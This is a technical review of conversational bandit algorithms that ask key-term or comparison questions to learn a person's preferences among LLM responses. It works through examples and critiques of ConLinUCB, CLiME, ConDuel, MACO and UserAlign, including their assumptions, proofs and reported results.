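A weakness of ConUCB's two-step estimate is that it is pulled towards θ̃ with the fixed strength 1 − η, however many answers θ̃ is based on. Suppose a key-term is only about humour, with the vector (0, 1), and a person has answered ten questions about it with 0.6 each time. Then they see C on a bad day and react with 0. With η = ½ and λ = 1, this one reaction halves ConUCB's estimate of the humour weight, from 0.55 to 0.27, despite the ten earlier answers.

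Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits*, replaced the two steps with one. Their framework, ConLinUCB, puts reactions and answers into the same ridge regression:

θ̂ = argmin Σ (x·θ − r)² + Σ (x̃_k·θ − r̃_k)² + λ‖θ‖².

The solution is still V⁻¹b, but V now also includes the outer products of the key-term vectors. Each answer counts as much as each reaction. In the example, the estimated humour weight falls only to 0.50. The algorithm then chooses arms by the ordinary LinUCB score.

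The framework works with any rule for choosing questions, and the paper proposes two. ConLinUCB-BS uses a *barycentric spanner*, a set of d key-terms from which every other key-term's vector can be built with coefficients between −1 and 1. The limit on the coefficients matters. Suppose the list also contains "concise", with the vector (0.9, 0.3). "Short" and "concise" point in slightly different directions, so in principle answers about those two determine everything, including the answer about "funny". But

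"funny" = −7.8 × "short" + 8 × "concise",

so any error in the two answers grows about eightfold. "Short" and "funny" form a spanner because "concise" is 0.98 × "short" + 0.12 × "funny". ConLinUCB-BS computes the spanner in advance and then draws each question from it at random:

k ~ uniform(B), where B is the spanner.

This is fast, but it ignores what the person has already said. ConLinUCB-MCR instead asks about the key-term with the largest confidence radius, meaning the one whose value is most uncertain:

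k = argmax α √(x̃_kᵀ V⁻¹ x̃_k).

After A has been shown once, the square root is 0.69 for "short" and 0.84 for "funny", so this rule also picks "funny". The rule still works if the list of key-terms changes from round to round, unlike a spanner computed in advance.

Wang and colleagues compared both rules with ConUCB over 1,000 rounds on synthetic data and over 5,000 rounds on data from the music site Last.FM and the film site MovieLens. The table shows how much lower the two rules' regret was than ConUCB's.

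| Data | Spanner | Largest confidence radius |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 50 arms per round | 37.0% | 43.1% |
| Synthetic, 500 arms per round | 50.4% | 53.8% |
| Last.FM, 50 arms per round | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| MovieLens, 50 arms per round | 13.1% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement on synthetic data seems to come from the joint regression. With 50 arms, a third version, which chose key-terms by a LinUCB-style score that favours attributes the person seems to like, had 34.9% lower regret than ConUCB. Choosing more informative questions added between two and eight percentage points. The spanner's main advantage is speed. On MovieLens, choosing questions took ConUCB 6,080 seconds in total, the confidence-radius rule 1,791 and the spanner 6.

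### Asking only when a direction is poorly known

ConLinUCB still follows a fixed schedule. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Power of Conversations*, object that such a schedule interrupts people whose taste is already clear and stays silent when the system is still unsure. Their algorithm CLiME decides when to ask by looking at V itself. The eigenvectors of V are perpendicular directions in the feature space, and each eigenvalue measures how much information the system has along its direction. In round t, CLiME looks for directions v whose eigenvalue λ_v is below a threshold κt. For each one it picks the key-term that lines up with v best,

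k = argmax |x̃_k·v|,

and schedules

n = ⌈(κt − λ_v)/c²⌉

questions about it. The constant c describes how well the list of key-terms covers the space: for every direction, some key-term must have an inner product of at least c with it, in absolute value. The number κ has to be smaller than c².

"Short" and "funny" have c = 0.59, so κ = 0.3 is allowed. Suppose the system has shown A three times. Then V = diag(4, 1), and the threshold in round 4 is 1.2. Only the humour eigenvalue, 1, is below it. The formula gives one question, which the system asks about "funny" because its inner product with the humour direction is 0.84, compared with 0.20 for "short".

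CLiME can check the eigenvalues in every round, at fixed intervals, or only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the number of questions grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But they drew 200 arms at random in each round, so the best arm kept changing and the recommendations themselves covered many directions.

With a fixed pool, CLiME never stops asking questions. Once the system has settled on B, showing it again adds no information about directions at right angles to B, while the threshold keeps rising. With κ = 0.3, the system would keep asking more than one question for every two showings of B. A smaller κ makes the questions less frequent but doesn't end them. Someone who wants one good note would need a different stopping rule, such as the cone test for identifying the best response.

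The second algorithm, CLiSK, keeps the fixed schedule and changes the questions. It adds random noise ε_k to each key-term's vector and asks about the one that then looks most attractive:

k = argmax (x̃_k + ε_k)·θ̂.

Each coordinate of ε_k comes from a normal distribution with variance ρ², cut off at −R and R. Liu and colleagues compare adding this noise to asking about "dark comedy" or "comedy-drama" instead of plain "comedy". Without the noise, the rule would keep choosing attributes the person is already known to like. CLiSK-ME uses CLiME's test to decide when to ask and the noisy vectors to decide what to ask about.

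All three algorithms had at least 14.6% lower regret than the best earlier method over 6,000 rounds, on synthetic data and on data from MovieLens, Last.fm and Yelp. Part of CLiSK's advantage may come from how the model treats noise. The paper describes the perturbations as small, but the experiments set both ρ² and R to 1. With the 50 features of the synthetic data, the typical perturbation is then 3.8 times as long as the key-term's own vector. The model assumes people answer about the perturbed vector with no more noise than usual, so one such question gives about as much information as 15 showings. Regret fell as R rose from 0.1 to about 2, which fits this explanation, although changing ρ² made little difference.

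A real system would also have to put the perturbed vector into words. "Dark comedy" is close in meaning to "comedy", but adding a random step almost four times the length of the original vector probably produces a vector that no phrase describes.

### The list of attributes

All these algorithms take the list of key-terms as given, and the experiments used whatever labels were available. For Yelp, these were business categories. For Last.FM and MovieLens, they were tags that users had given to artists and films. Wang and colleagues kept up to 20 tags for each item, which left 2,726 key-terms for Last.FM and 5,585 for MovieLens. For Toutiao, software extracted keywords from the articles, and the researchers dropped those that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. They gave an item's key-terms equal weights, so an article that mentions basketball in passing counts as much towards "basketball" as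 one entirely about it.

LLM responses do not come with attribute labels. A developer can write a list of style words and have the model produce responses to match, as Dai and colleagues did, and so know from the start which words go with which responses. Otherwise, a person or another model has to read the responses and label them.

If the list of key-terms misses a direction, no number of questions will reveal the person's taste in it. Suppose the only key-term is "short". The questions could then never separate brevity from humour. Adding "concise" would barely help, because the two terms differ only slightly in humour. The system would have to subtract two nearly equal answers to learn anything about it, and the difference would be much smaller than the noise. The system can still learn about humour by showing funny drafts, but the questions won't help.

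A spanner needs at least as many key-terms as there are features, and 13 style words can span at most 13 dimensions of a 64-number embedding. CLiME requires more, because Liu and colleagues assume that c is close to 1. They call this assumption mild, which is true in two dimensions but not in 50. If 50 key-terms are at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, c is 0.14, and the formula above gives 50 times as many questions as it would with c = 1. Reaching c = 0.9 would take more than 10¹⁸ key-terms, by a standard bound on how much of a sphere each one can cover, whereas the synthetic data had 1,000. MACO, the algorithm of Dai and colleagues for LLM responses, relies on a similar condition.

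These figures assume that readers' preferences can vary along any direction of the embedding. If readers of short notes differ mainly in how they feel about length, tone and formality, a short list could be enough, and the developer would do better to describe the responses by those features than by the whole embedding.

### Does an attribute's value equal the average of its items?

ConUCB and ConLinUCB both treat someone's answer about "funny" as reflecting the average value of the funny drafts. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Conversational Preference Elicitation with Bandit Feedback*, argue that people think of the best examples instead. In their example, a system asks someone about fast food and gets a positive answer. The person then turns down its suggestion of Subway, because they ate there recently, but accepts KFC. A system that averages would count the rejection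 of Subway against fast food as a whole, even though the person likes fast food because of places like KFC.

A survey of 55 people tested the idea in three categories: hotpot, fine dining and coffee. Each person rated the category from 1 to 5 and then rated ten restaurants drawn at random from 50 in that category. The average restaurant rating was below the category rating in all three. The average for the top 20% of restaurants was much closer to the category rating.

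The survey is small, and its restaurant average may be too low. The paper mentions an "I have never tried" option only for categories, so if people also had to rate restaurants they didn't know, they may have chosen middling scores. A second analysis, of seven restaurant categories on Yelp, gives less support. Yelp users rate restaurants, not categories, so the researchers estimated each category's rating by averaging its restaurants' ratings, weighted by number of reviews. This estimate was closer to the average of the top half of restaurants than to the simple average, but that only shows that restaurants with more reviews tend to have higher ratings.

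If people do answer with the best example in mind, the error can change which draft the system returns. Our person's favourite funny draft is B, worth 1.0, while the average for "funny" is 0.44. Suppose they have reacted to A with 0.8 and now answer 1.0 for "funny". ConLinUCB's estimate becomes (0.38, 0.51). B still comes first, but C overtakes A. If the system asks about "funny" three times and gets 1.0 each time, C overtakes B as well, because the system treats a high score for an attribute of their favourite draft as a preference for as much of that attribute as possible.

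Zuo and colleagues built this view of attributes into two algorithms. They also treat a question as an action with a reward of its own, so that asking about an attribute the person dislikes adds to the regret. The simpler algorithm, Hier-UCB, uses no feature vectors. It keeps an average reward μ̂ and a confidence radius ρ = √(3 ln t / 2n) for every key-term and every item, where n is the number of times it has tried that option. In each step it finds the key-term k with the highest μ̂ + ρ, and then the item a with the highest μ̂ + ρ among those that k describes. If

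μ̂_a − γρ_a ≥ μ̂_k + γρ_k,

it shows the item. Otherwise it asks about the key-term first. The constant γ sets how sure the system must be before it stops asking. With 40 responses in eight groups of five, the system can look for the best of eight groups and then the best of five responses, instead of searching all 40. This works only if the best response is in the group the person rates highest, which the authors' regret analysis assumes.

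Hier-LinUCB applies the same test with linear estimates in place of the averages. In simulations on data from Yelp, Last.FM and MovieLens, it ended with lower regret than LinUCB and ConUCB. It was slower than ConUCB to reach high rewards on MovieLens, which had 5,585 key-terms for only 2,000 items. It also switched from questions to recommendations at different times for different users, as intended.

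The simulations set a key-term's reward to half that of its best item. This favours algorithms designed around the best item and also makes the switching rule work, because the rule stops the questions only when an item looks clearly better than its key-term. If the person instead values "funny" at 1.0 because B is worth 1.0, the item and the key-term are equal apart from noise, and the system keeps asking.

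### Asking people to compare two attributes

"Are you interested in digital products?" is hard to answer for someone who loves e-books and hates video games. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Dueling Bandits in Generalized Linear Models*, use this example to argue for comparative questions, such as "Do you prefer digital products or video games?" Their algorithm, ConDuel, has people compare both items and key-terms. It models the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula applied to key-term vectors:

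P(person prefers k to k′) = σ(θ*·(x̃_k − x̃_k′)).

The person in the running example would choose "short" over "funny" 61% of the time. ConDuel estimates θ* by maximum likelihood from all the comparisons together, with a penalty on long vectors.

It draws the two key-terms for each question independently from a barycentric spanner. This works less well for comparisons than for single questions. With two features, the spanner has two key-terms, so the only possible comparison is "short" against "funny". Repeating that question gives information about only one direction, (1.01, −0.64). In general, the differences between d key-terms span at most d − 1 dimensions, so the questions always give no information about at least one direction. The paper's regret bound depends on the amount of information in the worst-covered direction, and for a fixed spanner that amount is zero. Comparisons between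 items or key-terms from outside the spanner can provide the missing information.

A variant called ConDuel-MaxInp doesn't have this restriction. It searches all the key-terms for the pair whose difference is most uncertain:

(k, k′) = argmax √((x̃_k − x̃_k′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x̃_k − x̃_k′)),

where V is built from the differences compared so far. Yang and colleagues tested both versions with ten features and ten questions every 50 rounds. On Last.FM and MovieLens, over 10,000 rounds, the variant had the lowest regret, and ConDuel did slightly better than a version that paired key-terms at random.

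They also compared ConDuel with RelativeConUCB, an earlier algorithm that fits comparisons into ConUCB's linear regression. One version records a 1 for the preferred key-term and a 0 for the other. Another records the difference between their vectors with a value of 1, as if every preference were equally strong. RelativeConUCB did worst, but the simulated users followed the logistic model that ConDuel assumes, so the result is weak evidence of which would do better with real people.

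Comparing two attributes, like comparing two drafts, can't show that the person dislikes both. It also leaves unclear what people mean by "funny". If our person judges each attribute by its best example, they will have trouble choosing between "short" and "funny", because B is the best example of both.

### Questions written by a language model

A language model can write its own questions, so the system doesn't have to depend on a fixed list, and developers train models to do this when a request is unclear. The model could read the two drafts with the highest estimated values and ask about whatever distinguishes them. If those are A and B, it might ask, "Would a joke be welcome, or is this a formal invitation?" A list of style words is unlikely to contain that question. The reply may also mention something that the features don't cover, for instance that the host has just been bereaved.

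To use the reply in a bandit algorithm, the system still has to represent the question as a vector. It could label the drafts in the pool with the new attribute and average them, as ConUCB does, or it could embed the question's text directly. Either way the vector is an estimate, and an error in it makes the system update the wrong weights. Suppose the system asks, "Would you like something quick and funny?" and represents this as a question about humour alone, (0, 1). The person takes it as a question about both qualities, closer to (0.6, 0.8), and answers 0.96. The system then records a humour weight of 0.96, when the true weight is 0.6. A fixed list has the same problem, but a developer can check 13 style words by hand before anyone uses them. Questions written on the spot need an automatic check, such as having a second model label the same drafts and dropping the question if the labels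 disagree.

The system can also skip the vector and give the language model the person's reply as text, so that the model can pick a draft or write a new one. This avoids the averaging assumption and the need for a list that covers every direction. But the system then has no information matrix, which ConLinUCB and CLiME use to work out which question would be most useful next.

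## Key-term questions applied to LLM responses: MACO

MACO, short for Multi-Agent Conversational Online Learning, uses a fixed list of key-terms to search a finite pool of LLM responses. Dai and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The "agents" are devices, such as one person's phone, tablet and laptop. Each device has its own pool of responses, but they all learn the same preference vector θ*, and a central server combines their data. MACO works in phases instead of using an upper-confidence-bound score, and at the end of each phase it removes the responses that look clearly worse than the best one.

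### Phased elimination and G-optimal design

*Distributed Bandit Learning* (2019) describes phased elimination for a single device. At the start of each phase, the system decides how often to show each remaining response. It then collects the ratings, estimates θ* by least squares, and removes every response whose estimated value is too far below the highest. Each phase is about four times as long as the one before, because halving the permitted error takes four times as much data.

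A removed response never comes back, so the estimates have to be accurate for every survivor. How accurate they are depends on how the system divides its showings. If π(x) is the share of showings that goes to response x, the information per showing is

S(π) = Σ π(x) x xᵀ,

and the squared uncertainty about a response x is proportional to xᵀS(π)⁻¹x. A *G-optimal design* is the set of shares that makes the largest of these uncertainties as small as possible. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) restates, that smallest possible maximum is exactly d, the number of features.

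Suppose a pool of 40 drafts contains 39 near-copies of draft A, which is short and plain, and draft C, which is very funny. If the system shows all 40 equally often, only one showing in 40 tests the person's taste for humour, and the uncertainty figure for C is 40. The G-optimal design splits the showings equally between C and the copies of A, which lowers the figure to 2 for every draft.

For one device, this design is easy to compute because it is a convex problem that the Frank-Wolfe method solves. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) notes that a good design needs only about d different responses. The difficulty comes from having several devices with different pools. If the drafts on the phone differ only in brevity and those on the laptop only in humour, ratings from the phone don't help the laptop. The Fed-PE algorithm, from *Federated Linear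 Contextual Bandits* (2021), coordinates the devices through the server, but each device must upload its list of surviving responses. The extended version of *FedConPE* (2024) also points out that nobody knows an efficient way to compute the joint design when all devices share one θ*.

*FedConPE* (Li, Liu and Lui, 2024) solved this with key-term questions. Each device computes a G-optimal design for its own pool, and the server asks about the directions that the device's responses cover poorly. MACO omits this design. Each device shows its surviving responses equally often, and questions supply the missing information. Its formulas are otherwise those of FedConPE with one constant set to 1.

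In the pool with 39 copies of A, the G-optimal design would show C 82 times in the first phase (with four devices, 5,000 rounds and δ = 0.1). If the list has a key-term purely about humour, MACO shows C five times and asks about humour 78 times. The questions replace showings of C almost one for one. Regret includes the loss from each showing of C but no loss for a question, so this lowers regret for the person in the running example, who likes A better than C. But it takes more of their time, because on each device they give 200 ratings and answer 78 questions, compared with 164 ratings under the G-optimal design.

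### One phase, step by step

In phase p, each device starts with its n surviving responses and computes the information matrix for equal shares:

S = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ.

All the vectors have length 1, so the eigenvalues of S add up to 1 and their average is 1/d. The device sends the server every eigenvector v whose eigenvalue λ is below the threshold

h = 3 / (4(1 − 4⁻ᵖ)d).

In the first phase, the threshold h is exactly 1/d, so at least one direction falls below it unless the pool covers all directions equally. In later phases, h drops towards 3/(4d).

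For each weak eigenvector, the server picks the key-term with the largest inner product, x̃_k·v, and tells the device to ask about it

⌈2d(h − λ) · 4ᵖ · L / β²⌉ times.

Here β describes how well the list of key-terms covers the feature space, and L = ln(2Km ln T/δ), where K is the size of the starting pool and m the number of devices. The device also shows each surviving response

⌈2d · 4ᵖ · L / n⌉ times

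and collects a rating each time. It can mix questions and showings in any order.

The device then adds up its data in two sums and uploads them. G is the sum of the outer products of all the vectors it showed or asked about, and W is the sum of the same vectors, each multiplied by the person's rating or answer. The server adds the sums from all devices and phases and computes θ̂ = G⁻¹W. This is the joint regression of ConLinUCB without the penalty, although Dai and colleagues allow an identity matrix in G when there are many features. Finally, each device removes every response whose estimated value is more than

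2¹⁻ᵖ / √m

below the highest in its pool.

For example, suppose four devices each hold all four drafts of the dinner note, T is 5,000, δ is 0.1, β is 1, and the estimates are exactly right.

| Phase | Drafts left | Smallest eigenvalue | Threshold | Showings per draft, per device | Questions per device | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 | 0 | D |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.40 | 169 | 34 | C |
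| 3 | A, B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1,013 | 569 | A |

The four drafts cover both directions equally, so MACO asks no key-term questions in the first phase. Without D, the weak direction is D's own, (−0.6, 0.8), and the closest key-term is "funny". But if v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the software may return either. If it returns (0.6, −0.8), the rule as printed picks "short", whose inner product with that vector is only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for "funny" with the original vector. Using the absolute value of the inner product, as CLiME does, selects "funny" for either sign.

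In phase 3, the questions help the system choose between A and B because the weak direction, partly by luck, is the one in which they differ. If the drafts had eight more features and were average in all of them, the threshold would fall to 0.08. The direction that separates A from B, at 0.10, would then pass, and MACO would ask only about the eight directions in which the two drafts are identical. Those answers can help another device with a different pool, but not someone choosing between A and B.

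With a single device and a single pool, phased elimination works without key-term questions, because ratings chosen by a G-optimal design are enough to make the estimates accurate for every remaining response.

### The first phase with 40 responses

A more realistic case has d = 10 features, 40 responses on each of four devices, T = 5,000 and δ = 0.1. Then L is 10.2, and the formula for showings gives 2 × 10 × 4 × 10.2 / 40 = 20.4, which rounds up to 21. Each device therefore shows every response 21 times, which takes 840 rounds. If one person owns all four devices, they give 3,360 ratings before MACO removes any responses, which takes over nine hours at ten seconds per rating.

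MACO also asks key-term questions. If the pool has no information about a direction, λ is 0 and MACO asks the same question 82 times, even if a key-term matches the direction perfectly. Suppose the responses have a lot in common, so that one eigenvalue is 0.55 and the other nine are 0.05. All nine are below the threshold of 0.1, and each leads to 41 questions, for a total of 369 per device.

After the first phase, with probability at least 90%, no estimated value is off by more than 0.25. MACO then removes the responses whose estimated values are more than 0.5 below the best, so a response that is really up to 1.0 worse may survive. Draft D, which is worth nothing to the person in the running example, could still be in the pool. The second phase takes about 3,300 more rounds and the third about 13,000, so only two phases fit into 5,000 rounds.

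Much of this effort is needed because the formulas cautiously allow for noise with a standard deviation of 1, even though values lie between −1 and 1. If the noise in a person's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same accuracy would take 1/25 of the data. In the first phase, showing each response once would then be enough, with at most four repeats of a question.

### Are repeated answers new evidence?

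Asking a question 82 times helps only if the errors in the answers are independent, so that they average out. The proofs for both algorithms depend on this, and the extended version of *FedConPE* draws the noise separately for every rating and answer. But someone who says they like humorous notes will remember saying so a minute later, and if they took "humorous" to mean "sarcastic" the first time, they will probably do so again. MACO would then give that misunderstanding 82 times the weight of an accurate reaction to one draft.

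The cost is easy to calculate. If the errors in any two answers have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the 82 answers are worth two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only nine. The confidence level δ then no longer means what it says, because the system believes it has far more evidence than it does.

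The same problem affects the 21 showings of each response. Spreading the repeats over several days or rewording the questions would reduce the correlation, but a reworded question may need a slightly different vector. Asking each question once or twice and treating the remaining uncertainty as permanent would be more natural, but the formulas for the number of repeats would then no longer apply.

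### The coverage condition

MACO's guarantee also needs a coverage condition like CLiME's, except that here the sign counts. For every vector v of length 1, some key-term must satisfy

x̃_k·v ≥ β,

with β close to 1. Dai and colleagues say that an orthonormal basis, meaning d key-terms of length 1 at right angles to one another, is enough. Li, Liu and Lui make the same remark about FedConPE, which has the same condition.

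A basis of key-terms doesn't satisfy this condition. With two features and the key-terms (1, 0) and (0, 1), both inner products with (−0.71, −0.71) are negative, so no positive β satisfies the condition as written. Taking absolute values fixes the sign problem, but with d features a basis then guarantees only β = 1/√d, which is 0.32 for ten features and 0.06 for 256.

This matters because the number of repeats is divided by β². Dai and colleagues prove that the number of questions in a phase, as a fraction of the number of showings, is at most

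β⁻² (3 / (4(1 − 4⁻ᵖ)) − dγ),

where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. In the worst case γ is 0, and in the first phase the limit is then 1/β². For 40 responses and four devices, this gives:

| Features | β | Most repeats of one question in phase 1 | Limit on questions per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 (basis) | 818 | 10 |
| 256 | 0.06 (basis) | 20,917 | 256 |

A limit of ten questions per showing does not protect the user from too many questions, and it conflicts with FedConPE's assumption of at most one question per round.

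A longer list of key-terms raises β, but only slowly. By the sphere-covering bound used for CLiME, reaching β = 0.9 requires at least 12,500 key-terms with ten features, or half as many if signs don't matter. With 256 features, it requires at least 10^90.

Even the larger number of repeats may not be enough. In the full version of the paper, *Multi-Agent Conversational Online Learning for Adaptive LLM Response Identification* (2025), Dai, Xie and colleagues argue that the questions bring every direction up to the threshold. To prove this, they split a key-term's vector into a part along the weak direction and a part perpendicular to it, but they leave out the cross terms when they multiply the parts. The argument is therefore exact only if the vector lies entirely along the weak direction.

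MACO's way of choosing key-terms can fail completely when the key-terms form a basis. Suppose there are three features and the weak directions are (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, −0.5, −0.5). The first key-term, (1, 0, 0), is the closest to both, so MACO would ask only about that one. Repeating the question would never add information about (0, 0.71, 0.71), which is also a weak direction.

A different rule for choosing questions would solve this. If the system asks about all d key-terms in the basis equally often, information rises by the same amount in every direction, and the total number of questions stays within the limit for β = 1, apart from rounding. An orthonormal basis is therefore enough to cover the space, but not with MACO's rule of picking the single closest key-term.

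Dai and colleagues used 13 style words in their experiments, each represented by a vector of 256 numbers. Thirteen vectors are too few to form a basis, and many directions are at right angles to all of them, so β is 0. Dai and colleagues still set β to 1 in the algorithm. A pool of 40 responses also gives no information about at least 216 of the 256 directions, and questions about 13 words can't cover them all.

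### The experiments

Dai and colleagues tested MACO on two sets of responses they built themselves. For the first, they combined the 13 style words in 510 ways. For the second, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered five questions in pairs of styles, which produced 455 responses. They drew the pools at random from all 455, so a pool of 40 usually contained answers to several different questions. Finding the best response in such a pool partly means finding the right topic, which someone who has asked for one dinner note doesn't need to do.

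The tests used only simulated users. Each user's preference vector came from the embedding of a style, and ratings were based on cosine similarity, so the ratings follow the linear model by construction. The tests can show how fast an algorithm finds θ* when the linear model holds, but not whether an embedding captures what makes a reader prefer one joke to another.

The experiments compared MACO with seven other algorithms: LinUCB, ConUCB, three versions of ConLinUCB, Arm-Con, and TRIPLE-SH, an elimination method for choosing prompts. On the 510 responses, with pools of 40 or 50, four devices and 100,000 rounds, MACO's regret was at least 8.29% lower than that of the best competitor, ConLinUCB-MCR.

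The differences were much larger on two public datasets, with 1,000 rounds. StyleEval contains responses in styles such as "polite" and "romantic". These are some of the total regrets on it:

| Algorithm | Google embeddings, 4 devices | Google embeddings, 16 devices | OpenAI embeddings, 4 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 39.0 | 153.1 | 55.0 |
| ConUCB | 237.6 | 960.3 | 190.4 |
| Arm-Con | 425.9 | 1,743.0 | 319.8 |
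| ConLinUCB-MCR | 439.7 | 1,793.3 | 382.1 |
| LinUCB | 495.7 | 2,025.2 | 401.2 |
| ConLinUCB-BS | 991.7 | 4,011.7 | 781.5 |

With four devices, MACO's regret was 83.6% lower than ConUCB's with Google's embeddings and 71.1% lower with OpenAI's. The paper reports reductions of "at least" 79.56% and 71.08%, so it understates the first. The other dataset, from the company Gretel, has prompts in six languages, which the researchers extended to 20 with GPT-4o. On that dataset, the reductions calculated from the regrets in the full version are 85.3% and 69.2%, while the paper reports 80.07% and 69.23%.

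ConLinUCB-BS did twice as badly as LinUCB, which asks no questions, and ConUCB did better than every version of ConLinUCB. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order on films and music, and the AAAI paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is the spanner, which needs as many independent key-terms as there are features.

MACO also had the advantage of combining the data from all devices, while each of the other algorithms ran separately on each device and so learned from a quarter of the ratings or less. FedConPE's results suggest how much this can matter. On synthetic data and on data about films, music and businesses, Li, Liu and Lui found that FedConPE's regret was at least 5.25% lower than the best competitor's with one device, and at least 37.05% lower with ten. Dai and colleagues did not test MACO with a single device.

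Sharing data doesn't explain MACO's lead on StyleEval, though. If it did, each device should do better as more devices join. The theory predicts that total regret grows with the square root of the number of devices, so regret per device should halve between four devices and 16. It fell only from 9.8 to 9.6. The paper describes the growth in total regret as slower than linear, but that is barely true here, and on the multilingual data with OpenAI's embeddings the growth was slightly faster than linear.

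The results don't fit the published formulas either. On StyleEval, even with only ten features, the first phase would take about 800 of the 1,000 rounds, with MACO showing all responses equally often. MACO's regret could then be as low as 39 only if LinUCB were about ten times worse than choosing at random. For another test, the paper reports six phases in 5,000 rounds, but under the formulas, reaching the sixth phase would take about 28,000 rounds even with a single feature. The experiments must have used a much shorter schedule, for which the paper proves no guarantee.

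The contribution of the questions is also unclear, because the AAAI paper doesn't report how many MACO asked. Dai and colleagues varied β in the full version, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 should increase the number of questions by about 27%, but regret after 100,000 rounds changed by less than 0.1%. At that point, more questions about the same words seem to have made no difference.

The argument for leaving out the G-optimal design is speed. Over 5,000 rounds with four devices, MACO took about 2.6 seconds without the design and between 6.3 and 14.3 seconds with it, while ConLinUCB-BS took about 18. The average rewards with and without the design were almost identical. But six phases on four devices need only 24 designs, so each one took less than half a second. A person reading responses wouldn't notice that delay, and using the design could mean they have dozens fewer questions to answer.

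Later work has made some parts of these tests more realistic. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses task categories as key-terms for choosing which of several LLMs should answer a query. The rewards are the models' recorded scores, but the answers to key-term questions still come from a fitted preference vector. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, one LLM writes questions about hotels in ordinary language, and a second copy of the same model works out the user's order of priorities. The two copies are likely to interpret a word like "comfortable" in the same way, but a real guest may interpret it differently.

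## The case for comparing whole responses adaptively

Someone who sees drafts A and B side by side only has to say which one they would rather send. They don't need to know what the system means by "funny", or even why they prefer one draft, and nobody has to write a list of key-terms in advance. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the example of an eye test. The doctor shows one lens after another and asks "better or worse?", and a handful of answers is enough to find a good prescription among millions. The patient needs no vocabulary for lenses, but the doctor has to know how the lenses relate to one another, just as the system needs a feature vector for each response.

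Some evidence suggests that people express their preferences better by choosing than by describing them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. The model predicted 74% of a person's decisions about new lotteries from the choices and 71% from the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI model did about as well as the choices, which suggests that words can carry the information but people struggle to find them. Still, the gap between people's choices and their own instructions is small, the model predicted a quarter of the people better from their instructions, and lotteries are very different from jokes.

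*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a system that picks an LLM for someone by having them compare answers. The system helped little when people had a few well-specified aims and more when their aims were hard to state.

A list of attributes can also leave out something important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven attributes, such as creativity, mattered to them and then rated LLM responses out of 100. Responses that were one standard deviation longer tended to be rated 5.6 points higher, but the survey hadn't asked about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in their own words gave length less weight, though, so a direct question about length might have picked up this preference.

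Comparisons take effort too, because the person has to read two drafts to give one answer. The system therefore has to choose pairs from which it can learn a lot about the person's preferences.

### What one answer rules out

Suppose for now that the person always picks the draft with the higher value. If they prefer A to D, then θ*·(A − D) is positive. Since A − D = (1.6, −0.8), their weight on humour must be less than twice their weight on brevity. The answer rules out half of the space of weight vectors, called a half-space.

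This answer also implies that the person prefers B to C, because B − C = (0.8, −0.4) points in the same direction as A − D. The system therefore doesn't need to ask about B and C.

Jamieson and Nowak studied how far such inferences can go, using a model in which each person has an ideal point in the feature space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The model can represent someone who wants a little humour but not too much, and it includes the linear model as a special case. With two features, their formula gives 17,006 possible orders of 20 items, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ if any order is possible. Any method therefore needs at least 15 yes-or-no answers to find the right order, instead of 62.

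With their algorithm, the user compares a pair only if earlier answers don't already settle it. The average number of questions grows like d log n for n items and d features. Choosing pairs at random does much worse, because the system could have worked out most of the answers already. With 20 items and two features, random selection needs at least 135 of the 190 possible pairs for an even chance of determining the whole order.

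However, the saving depends on having few features. With at least n − 1 features, the same formula allows every order of the n items. An answer then settles other pairs only in combination with other answers, as when A over B and B over C imply A over C. Pădurean and colleagues used 64 features for pools of 20 texts and 512 for pools of 40 images, so their features rule out no order.

### UserAlign, step by step

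UserAlign, the algorithm of Pădurean and colleagues, looks only for the best response, not the full ranking. It assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with linear values, that θ* has length at most S, and that no two responses' vectors are more than 1 apart. In each step it does the following:

1. It fits θ̂ to the answers so far by maximum likelihood. If z is the winner's vector minus the loser's, θ̂ minimises the loss ℒ(θ) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−θ·z)) among vectors of length at most S.
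2. It forms a confidence region of all weight vectors of length at most S with ℒ(θ) ≤ ℒ(θ̂) + β.
3. It takes the response with the highest estimated value, x·θ̂, as the current best.
4. It looks for the strongest challenger. For every other response x′ and every θ in the region, it computes how far x′ would beat the current best x, which is θ·(x′ − x), and picks the response with the largest possible lead.
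5. If that lead is at most ε, it stops and returns the current best. Otherwise it asks the person to compare the two.

The challenger is the response that could beat the current best by the largest margin, given the information so far. Unlike a response chosen by LinUCB, the challenger doesn't need to be good.

On its own, the confidence region shrinks very slowly. The paper sets

β = 10d ln(St/4d + e) + 2(S + e − 2) ln(1/δ)

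after t comparisons. With 64 features, S = 3 and δ = 0.05, β is 662 at the start and then rises. One answer can add at most 3 to the difference between ℒ(θ) and ℒ(θ̂), so the region can't exclude a single weight vector before about 450 comparisons. Until then, the challenger is simply the response least like the current best.

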